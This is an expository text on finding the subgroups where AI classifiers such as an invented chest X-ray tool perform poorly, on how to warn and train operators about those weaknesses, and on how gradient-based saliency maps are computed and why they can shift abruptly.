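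One result resembles the invented X-ray example. In the test with wrong labels, "portable" kept appearing as a distinguishing term because it was a sign of frontal views, the ones affected by the planted fault. A radiologist could still use the word as a warning, but an engineer who mistook it for the cause would investigate the machines instead of the labels.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a simplified version of Domino to ordinary chest X-rays, fitting the groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another. Most groups scored around 90%, but the search consistently found some below 60%. Grouping the images by the 20 recorded properties, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak. The weak groups did not correspond well to any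 of those properties, so it was unclear from the records what their members had in common.

In the same study, a skin cancer model was right on only 5% of one group, which contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers. Nearly all of its errors in that group must have been false alarms, since there were only 17 cancers to miss. An operator who heard only "5% accuracy" might think the model was mostly missing cancers.

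Searches based on embeddings can miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages deep networks to ignore irrelevant variation, which may include the differences in image acquisition that cause errors. *AttributionScanner* (2024) warns that Domino's automatic descriptions can be wrong when the images differ greatly from the captioning model's training images.

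Another approach is to choose the properties first and have software tag each case with them. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) tagged images with properties that safety experts care about, such as how much of a pedestrian is hidden, and then ran a table search similar to Slice Finder. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemSlicer, which uses a language model to tag cases by any criterion the user writes. This suits an operator who already suspects something, such as a content reviewer, who could ask for all the sarcastic comments. Every slice has a name from the start, but the search can't find a problem that nobody suspected.

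### Whether people can tell what a group has in common

When software returns a group of images without a reliable name, a person has to work out what the images share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down where a model that detects objects in everyday photographs seemed to underperform in each group. The groups came from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random draw of the model's errors.

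The researchers then looked for other images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching images than on images of the object in general. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot and 35% of those based on random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

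Descriptions that matched most of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups these two programs produced.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the programs look for errors, and so pick the failures out of a larger set of similar images on which the model mostly does well. Suppose a search of the X-ray tool's mistakes returned 20 images of patients with pacemakers. The tool might be right on the other 500 patients with pacemakers, but the 20 images would not show that.

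This matters more as newer methods concentrate on errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms its groups from errors alone, and recovers known weak groups better than the methods it was compared with. Liu and colleagues saw a similar improvement in a preliminary test. Both results concern finding the right images, not whether people then describe them correctly. With any method, the tester has to describe the group, collect all the cases that fit the description, including those the model got right, and measure the model on all of these cases.

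The students knew machine learning but were not experts in the subject of the images. The experiment therefore can't show whether radiologists would name a group of X-rays better or be quicker to see a familiar pattern that isn't there.

### Finding out how the system behaves in a group

An error rate tells an operator how often to expect a mistake but not what tends to cause it. Regional explanations of behaviour can help here. Britton's VINE starts from the curves described earlier, each of which traces the model's prediction for one case as a single input changes. It then works in three steps:

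1. Group the curves by their slopes, so that cases belong together if the input pushes their predictions in the same direction, whatever level they start from.
2. For each group, find the one yes-or-no question about another property that best separates its members from everyone else.
3. Merge two groups if their questions use the same property and direction, and nearly the same cut-off (within 5% of the property's range).

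VINE works on tables, so for the X-ray tool an analyst would combine the recorded properties with the earlier brightness experiment, in which the overall average stayed flat. Grouping the 10,000 curves by slope would separate a large set that rises slightly with brightness from a small set that falls steeply, and the property that best distinguishes the two would be whether the image came from a portable machine. Brightening an image doesn't change the patient's condition, so many of the scores in the small set must be wrong. The radiologist would learn to be suspicious of a missing flag on a bright portable image, and the hospital would learn to check the portable machines' exposure settings, neither of which the 26% error rate would have suggested.

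Britton checked that VINE's rules reflect real interactions between inputs. On three datasets, 60–66% of the rules used one of the three inputs that an established statistic ranked as interacting most strongly with the input in question, compared with 23–30% for inputs chosen at random. This shows that the rules describe the model, but Britton did not test whether they help users.

Cohort explanation is a way to find which inputs matter most within each group. CohEx, the method of Meng and colleagues, picks some cases at random as centres and assigns every other case to the nearest one. It then repeatedly recomputes the explanations within the groups, as described earlier, and moves, adds or removes centres to make the explanations within each group similar, with a penalty for too many groups. It restarts several times from new random centres and keeps the best result.

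In Meng and colleagues' invented disease example, CohEx was the only one of six methods to find a group of patients for whom family history mattered more than age. A clinician could use this finding, unlike an error rate, to decide what to double-check. A mistake in the recorded family history could reverse the prediction for those patients but would hardly matter for others.

However, the groups CohEx finds change from one run to the next. Meng and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same data and compared the groupings on a scale where 100% means identical and 0% means no more alike than chance. CohEx scored between 33% and 44% on three tasks. REPID, another method, which divides the data by simple rules, scored 100% on two of the three. A hospital that wants to give staff a lasting rule should rerun the method and keep only the groups that reappear.

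### Groups that fail in daily use

A well-measured slice doesn't help operators who can't tell which cases belong to it. The hip fracture model did worse on subtle fractures, but a doctor has to see a fracture before judging it subtle. The pneumothorax slice has the same problem, because whether a case belongs to it depends on the diagnosis the model is supposed to help make. But operators can be told that a negative result isn't reassuring when the image shows no chest drain, which they can check. A group defined only as a cluster of embeddings can't be turned into a visible check like this, although software could assign new images to it and display a warning.

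The tags that define a slice may be wrong. Suppose the hospital's records did not name the machine, so software inferred it from the image. If the software tagged 800 images as portable and 70% of those tags were correct, the measured error rate of the tagged group would be 0.7 × 26% + 0.3 × 6.4%, or about 20%, which is lower than the slice's true rate of 26%. If the hospital checks a sample of the tags by hand, it can calculate the true rate from the measured one. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a general version of this correction. The simple form assumes that the model under test errs equally often on correctly and incorrectly tagged cases from the same group. This was not always true in their experiments, since a dark or blurred image can cause errors in both the tagging software and the model.

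The labels used to measure a system's errors can also be wrong. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", and a radiologist's review found that only 60% of the images showing degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". The model's AUROC on this group was 0.76, against 0.91 overall, but with labels that poor it is hard to say how much of the gap was due to the model. A hospital should have a specialist re-read a sample of the apparent errors before telling staff that a tool is weak on some group.

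Performance also drifts as patients, machines and treatments change. If the hospital checked 200 new portable images against radiologists' final reports, the interval would be about 6 points either way. That is enough to detect a fall from 74% to 64%, but not to 71%. A monthly check at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about once every 20 months even if nothing has changed, so the hospital should first respond to an alarm by checking more images. Bissoto and colleagues designed their version of Domino to sort new images without using the right answers. A hospital could use it to see whether a weak group is becoming more common, but would still need checked answers to measure accuracy.

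Updates also need to be checked group by group. A new version of the X-ray tool could raise overall accuracy from 92% to 93% while accuracy on portable images fell from 74% to 70%, if accuracy on all other images rose to 95%. Chung and colleagues suggest running both versions on the same cases, subtracting the old loss from the new one, and searching for slices where the difference is large. This can reveal groups that the update made worse, even if they were never weak before. For cases where retesting every slice is impractical, as it may be with systems built on large language models, *CASPER* (2026) proposes a way to choose which slices to test first after a change.

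## Telling operators where the system is weak

The hospital now knows that the X-ray tool is wrong on 26% of portable images and about 6.4% of the others. Radiologists can use this finding only if someone turns it into a behaviour description, a short statement of how the system performs on a slice. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) argue in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that such a description should be actionable, simple and significant.

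An actionable description helps the operator decide whether to override the output, and how. A simple one is short and easy to remember. Earlier experiments found that people work best with an AI whose errors follow a simple pattern, and that extra detail about a model can make its errors harder to spot. A description is significant if the hospital includes only weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences, because people begin to ignore warnings they see all the time.

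Here are four possible wordings for the portable slice.

| Wording | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Performance may vary with acquisition conditions." | Bad. It gives no recognisable group, error rate or action. |
| "The tool is 74% accurate on portable images." | Incomplete. Radiologists can recognise the images, but 74% may sound good, and they get no comparison or advice. |
| "Ignore the tool on portable images." | Too strong. The tool is right on about three in four. |
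| "Portable image: the tool gets about 1 in 4 of these wrong (other images: 1 in 16). Ask for a second reading from a colleague who hasn't seen the result." | Good. It names a visible group, compares error rates and recommends a specific check. |

The last wording gives an error rate instead of an accuracy figure. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this choice on 175 students, who classified pictures of tissue with help from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of those samples, compared with 20% for students who read that 80% were correct and 29% for students who read neither. Only the gap between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the trials with the AI, so the case for stating errors instead of accuracy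 is weak. But the warning seems to do little harm, since all three groups did about equally well where the AI was right. Warnings also gave only partial protection, since people in a later experiment who received a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

Software can read the machine type from the image's record and show the message only on portable images, which are about one in twelve. If software can't recognise a slice, staff have to learn about it in training and remember it.

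It is less clear how many descriptions an operator can use. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suggest two measures for choosing which weaknesses to teach:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

For portable images, coverage is 208/800, or 26%, and the error ratio is 208/592, or 0.35. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, which means one wrong answer in three, but accept that medicine may need a lower one. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o had one topic above the cut-off, while the older GPT-3.5 had five. Stringham and colleagues expect five topics to burden users more than one, but did not test this. A cautious hospital would start with the one or two slices where a warning could prevent the most harm.

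### Whether descriptions improve decisions

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The three tasks were telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images, and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus behaviour descriptions. The researchers later excluded 16 people, most of them for failing an attention check.

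The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases (95%), two of five cases in one weak group (40%) and one of five in another (20%). In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were a pair of wren species and a pair of woodpecker species. The descriptions appeared only on the ten weak-group cases and stated how accurate the AI was on such cases or how often it confused the two classes. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases (73%).

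People with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks. The 95% interval for the difference was 6 to 22 points for reviews and 0 to 16 points for birds. The difference was not significant for satellite images, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time.

The most important test of the descriptions compares people who had them with people who saw only the AI's answers. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in any task. The experiment therefore shows that an AI with descriptions can be better than no AI, but not that adding descriptions generally improves on the AI alone.

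In the review task, participants with descriptions beat those working alone on ordinary cases but not on either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from greater reliance on the AI where no description appeared, perhaps because people took the absence of a warning as reassurance. That reliance was safe in the experiment because the researchers had described every weak group. In a hospital, an image without a description may belong to a weak group that nobody has found yet.

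The clearest evidence that descriptions help people catch errors comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and adding the descriptions removed this loss. With reviews, participants could have gained by reversing the AI's answers, because there were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong on seven of the ten weak cases. But the descriptions did not include this advice, and people working alone were right on only 56% of reviews, so many participants probably had no better answer of their own. Reversing the X-ray tool's answers on portable images would make things much worse, because most of those answers are right. A radiologist who reads the tool's error rate needs another source of evidence, which is why the good wording includes a recommendation for a second reading.

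Descriptions did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. A hospital therefore can't tell from a satisfaction survey whether its messages work.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving people this kind of information on every case. Its 272 participants judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, and one group saw the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals" beside each prediction. That group was right on 81.5% of cases, compared with 78.0% for people without the AI and 79.0% for people who saw only its predictions. People who saw the AI's confidence score instead did about as well, at 82.5%. Always accepting the AI's answer would have been right on 80% of cases.

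Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's errors so that the accuracy figure was high for half of them. Participants who saw the figure accepted more of these errors than people who saw only the predictions, and fewer of the errors where the figure was low. Some answers are wrong even in a slice with a good record, and a description can make those harder to catch.

### Teaching people before they start

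Another option is onboarding, which means training people before they use a system. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote a program, IntegrAI, that finds the groups and writes the lesson material. It looks for groups where people's present habits with the AI lead to mistakes, whether they rely on it too much or too little. For this it needs past cases with the right answers, people's own answers, and a record of when they used the AI's answer. It works as follows:

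1. Convert each case to an embedding, as Domino does.
2. Look for a region, defined by a central point and a distance around it, where a single rule ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would prevent the most mistakes. The gain is the sum, over all cases in the region, of the loss under people's present habits minus the loss under the rule. The search penalises regions that are too small, too large or too mixed for one rule.
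3. Keep the region if the gain is large enough, then search for the next one.
4. Give a language model 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and ask it to describe what sets the region apart.
5. Find the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. Add both to the examples, ask for a new description, and repeat.

In one example, the first description mentioned only highways at night. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description specified that the highways had little traffic.

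Each lesson began with a case from one region. Participants answered it and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the region's description, the recommended rule, how accurate people and the AI each were there, and more examples. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons with paid online participants on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the rules on screen as advice while they worked.

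| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler course, which used Domino's groups without the descriptions and rules, reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between the two courses could be chance, so it is uncertain how much the descriptions contributed.

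The lessons had no effect when people answered the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so ignoring it rarely helped, and because its explanations often already included statements of uncertainty. On-screen advice did not significantly help in either task.

All participants, including those who got no lessons, first read a card listing the AI's accuracy overall and on some groups of cases. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding lessons to the card, and the card may have helped too. But the traffic-light card's entry for images with one to four lights (62% accuracy) had the same flaw as the subtle-fracture slice, because participants had to spot the lights before they could use it.

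Stringham and colleagues re-examined the failure on exam questions. When they tested IntegrAI on topics where they knew a model was weak, its descriptions matched those topics only moderately, scoring at most 3.25 out of 5 on average. They then taught the original descriptions to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and asked them to predict when GPT-3.5 would fail, rather than to answer the questions themselves. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 made better predictions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because participants judged the same questions twice and there was no untaught group for comparison.

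The lesson raised correct predictions on elementary maths from 60% to 92% but lowered them on moral scenarios from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that did not fit them. A label such as "portable", which software can attach to the image, largely avoids this problem.

### What is known about professionals

Cabrera and Mozannar tested members of the public. Professionals can also miss a tool's weaknesses while using it, despite knowing more about their subject, as Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. An AI labelled 60 fictitious patients as either highly or less sensitive to a new drug, and 105 physicians decided whom to treat, learning after each decision whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict who would benefit, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.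 The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated it more effective in the first group. This is a reason to tell staff about a known weakness rather than wait for them to notice it.

Telling operators where a system is weak may not be enough. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, additional information about a tool did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decisions or how effective they thought the tool was, though neither measures whether they caught its errors.

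Practice may work better. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices in cancer diagnosis who trained with an AI's help were later better at telling its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. None of these studies tested a warning about a specific slice, so we can only extrapolate that one would help radiologists. A hospital could test this by showing the portable message to half its radiologists at first and comparing how many of the tool's errors each half corrects.

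### When a second reading is worth the time

The message recommends a second reading, which takes time away from other patients. It is worth doing if

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the reading

Suppose a second reading takes 10 minutes and an uncaught error does harm equivalent to 100 minutes of work. If the second reader catches every error, the reading is worthwhile when the error rate is above 10%. It prevents an average of 0.26 × 100 = 26 minutes of harm on portable images, but only 6.4 minutes on other images, which is less than the 10 minutes it takes.

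If the second reader catches only half the errors, the error rate has to exceed 20% for a second reading to save time. Portable images still exceed that rate, but the net benefit falls from 16 minutes per image to three. If the second reader catches less than about 38% of the errors, a second reading takes more time than it saves, even on portable images.

Second readers may well do that badly if they see the tool's answer first. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was correct, readers at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers. If those percentages carried over to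 portable chest X-rays, only the very experienced readers would catch enough errors to justify the time. Hiding the tool's answer until the second reader has reached a conclusion should help.

The calculation also holds only if the tool's answer would otherwise stand. If the first radiologist already corrects half its errors, the remaining error rate on portable images is 13%. A second reader is then worth the time if they catch all the remaining errors, but not if they catch only half. Second readers can also overturn correct answers. If they did this on 5% of the images the tool got right, the added harm would average 0.74 × 0.05 × 100 = 3.7 minutes per image. That is more than the three minutes gained when the first radiologist corrects none of the errors and the second catches half.

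An average error rate may also be too coarse for the decision. Suppose the tool flagged 192 of the 800 portable images and 160 of those flags were false alarms, while 48 of the 608 unflagged images showed disease. The tool made 208 errors in all, but it was wrong on 83% of the flagged images and only 8% of the unflagged ones. If each error of either kind causes 100 minutes of harm, only the flagged images need a second reading. If a missed disease causes 300 minutes of harm, the unflagged images need one too, because a reading that catches every miss prevents about 24 minutes of harm per image. The message should then give separate error rates for flagged and unflagged images.

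### Why not fix the weakness instead

Cabrera and colleagues say that repairs are often difficult, in response to the objection that behaviour descriptions leave operators to work around faults that developers should fix. Developers in earlier interview studies said that fixing one failure could cause others elsewhere, and some avoided updates for that reason. A repair may also require a large amount of new training data, which can be expensive or hard to find. A hospital that buys its software usually can't retrain it.

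These are good reasons to describe a weakness while waiting for a repair, but the developer should still attempt the repair. Second readings of 800 portable images take about 133 hours, and the hospital must spend that time again on every further 800. It can use this figure to press the supplier for a repair, or to decide to keep the tool off for portable images until the repair arrives.

A successful repair also makes the old message wrong. If a new version brought the error rate on portable images down to 8%, a second reading would take at least as much time as it saved, even if the second reader were perfect. The hospital should measure the error rate on these images again, then withdraw the message and tell staff why, because radiologists who have learned to doubt the tool on these images may go on doubting it.

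## How a saliency map is computed and why it can change abruptly

The warning about portable images is the same for all 800 of them, but imaging software can also add a saliency map for the single image on the screen. Computing the map usually starts with the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes as each input value changes slightly. In this section, "score" means the raw number that a network computes for a class before converting it into a probability.

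### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the simplest possible model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

S is the score for one class, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ is the weight of that pixel, and b is a constant. The size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it well if the image changes only very slightly. The weights in this approximation are the gradient:

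wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the change in the score per unit of change in pixel i, with all other pixels fixed. If it is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Software computes the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, so the map takes almost no time to produce. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the pixel's red, green and blue channels.

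Simonyan and colleagues describe the brightest pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, which is a measure of sensitivity. A radiologist who looks at the map probably wants to know instead which parts of the image the score came from. This requires attribution, which assigns each part of the input its share in the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) stresses that a gradient explains a variation in the output, not the output itself.

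A score's sensitivity to an input can differ from that input's contribution to the score, even in a weighted sum. Let S = 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, so the score is 1.1. The score is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but x₁ contributes only 0.2 and x₂ contributes 0.9.

### Integrated Gradients

Sensitivity and attribution come apart completely when a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example with a single input:

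f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger x. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so a plain gradient map would leave x blank even though x produced the whole score. The zero is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a small change in x would not change f, but it is useless as an attribution.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images this is usually a black picture. The attribution of pixel i is

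IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so the picture fades in from black. The integral is the average gradient of the score with respect to pixel i along this path. Multiplying this average by the pixel's total change in brightness gives the pixel's contribution to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

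In the example, x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the total change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole score.

The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Software can't compute the integral exactly, so it approximates it by adding up the gradients at a series of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of S(x) − S(x′), and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

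The choice of baseline affects the map. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so the pixel's attribution is also zero, however the network uses it. This could matter on a chest X-ray, where air looks dark. A collapsed lung leaves a dark area, and a black baseline tends to give low attributions to the pixels there, which a radiologist would check.

### A tiny change that moves the whole map

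The function f = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. At the point (1.00, 0.99), the score is 1.00 and only x₁ affects it, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. At (0.99, 1.00), where each input has changed by just 0.01, the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is now 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. If the inputs were two spots on an X-ray, the highlight would jump from one spot to the other while the tool's answer stayed the same.

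Integrated Gradients does not prevent this. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), x₁ is the larger input all the way, so it receives the full attribution of 1.00. On the line from (0, 0) to (0.99, 1.00), x₂ is larger and receives the full attribution instead.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed as a remedy for noisy-looking maps, does better here. It adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

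SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum, over n noisy copies, of M(x + ε)

M is the plain gradient with its plus and minus signs, n is the number of copies, and ε is fresh noise for every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The result is the score's average sensitivity to each pixel over many slightly altered versions of the image. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred σ at 10–20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest value, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

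With σ = 0.1, the noise in the difference between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.14. At (1.00, 0.99), x₁ is larger by only 0.01, so it remains larger in about 53% of the noisy copies. The averaged gradient is therefore 0.53 for x₁ and 0.47 for x₂, and these values swap after the move.

| Method | x₁ and x₂ at (1.00, 0.99) | x₁ and x₂ at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
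| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

SmoothGrad is stable because it describes a different function from the model's. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that it estimates the gradient of the model's average output over the noise. In the example, that average is about 1.05 at both points, whereas the real score is 1.00. The hospital's tool bases its decisions on the real score, which depends on only one input near this point.

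SmoothGrad would also give 0.53 and 0.47 with unlimited copies. With 50 copies, chance moves each figure by about 0.07, more than x₁'s lead, so two runs on the same image could rank the inputs differently unless the software reuses the same noise. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, for instance to darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples.

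The last row of the table shows the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, where it is used to divide a shared cost. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1.00 and x₂ adds nothing, but if x₂ comes first, it adds 0.99 and x₁ adds 0.01. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to x₁, which sets the minimum, while Shapley–Shubik splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Shapley–Shubik also takes a lot of computation, because an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and following just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

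### Why deep networks behave like this

The function max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The second term has the form max(0, z), which is called a ReLU. It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image networks contain huge numbers of ReLUs.

While every ReLU in a network stays on the same side of zero, the network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and its gradient is constant. When a change in the image pushes one ReLU across zero, the weights in this sum change abruptly. The space of possible images therefore divides into regions, each with its own gradient. The score is continuous across the border between two regions, but the gradient can jump.

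*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that, before training, the average distance from an input to the nearest of these borders is inversely proportional to the number of units, so doubling the units roughly halves the distance. The number of regions is still far below the theoretical maximum. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) reports that the neighbourhoods of training images tend to contain more regions than those of arbitrary points, which suggests that borders are especially dense around realistic images.

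Crossing a nearby border may not change the map much, because one unit among millions may have little influence. How much gradients differ between neighbouring inputs depends on the network's design. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that gradients in plain networks increasingly resemble white noise as layers are added, and that shortcut connections between layers greatly reduce this effect. That analysis, too, covers networks before training.

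Smilkov and colleagues moved an image in small steps towards a noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original, and tracked the gradient of a single pixel. The trained network classified every image on the way correctly, but the pixel's red, green and blue gradients fluctuated sharply, even relative to the largest gradient in the image. Because this example covers only one pixel in one image, it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

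Smilkov and colleagues considered such fluctuations essentially meaningless, which would justify averaging them away. They also allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, lean towards this view. They write that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and that smoothing makes a map easier to read but less faithful to the network. If they are right, a speckled map may accurately show that the model uses the image in a way no radiologist would.

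Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth curve, so their gradients no longer jump. They can still change very fast. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit for a network with one layer, whose output is H(w·x), a smooth function H of a weighted sum of the inputs:

change in the map ≤ C × ‖w‖² × change in the image

C is the greatest curvature of H, and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The limit is tight when the function is gently curved and the weights are small, but too loose to be useful when the function is sharply curved. Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar limit for Integrated Gradients. That limit also grows with the distance between the image and the baseline.

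A smooth version of max(x₁, x₂), which rounds off the corner, shows the effect of curvature. Its gradient with respect to x₁ is 1/(1 + e^(−k(x₁ − x₂))), where a larger k means a tighter bend. With k = 10, moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) changes this gradient from 0.52 to 0.48. With k = 1,000, the same move changes it from almost 1 to almost 0, which a radiologist could not distinguish from a jump.

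### Same probabilities, different maps

Raw class scores have a further weakness as a basis for maps. A network that chooses among several classes usually converts its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(c) = e^S(c) / (the sum of e^S(k) over all classes k)

S(c) is the score for class c and P(c) is its probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same quantity g(x) to every class score leaves every probability, and so every decision, unchanged for every image x. The top and bottom of the softmax fraction are both multiplied by e^g(x), which cancels. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function of the image.

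Suppose a network has one score for "disease" and one for "healthy", and g, the amount added to both scores, is 50 times the brightness of the top left pixel. The altered network gives exactly the same answers as the original, but a map of its "disease" score would highlight that corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, an image network. After the alteration, the maps computed from raw scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class of the image, while the maps computed from probabilities did not change.

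That alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same outputs and very different score gradients. The simplest protection is to compute the map from a probability or from the difference between two class scores, because g cancels in both. The difference may also suit a radiologist better, because it concerns why the network scored "disease" above "healthy".

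The argument does not apply to a tool that computes a single score for a yes-or-no question, such as the invented X-ray tool. The probability then determines the raw score, so there can be no hidden g. The same is true of the chest X-ray models trained in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), because they compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each finding.

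Score gradients often trace the outline of the right object, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because a network's scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, even though nobody trained the network to have one. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in ways that strengthened or weakened the match between the implicit model and real images. Gradients became clearer and more explanatory when the match improved, and less so when it worsened. A map may therefore resemble a diseased lung because the network has learned what diseased lungs look like, and may not show how the network tells them from healthy ones.

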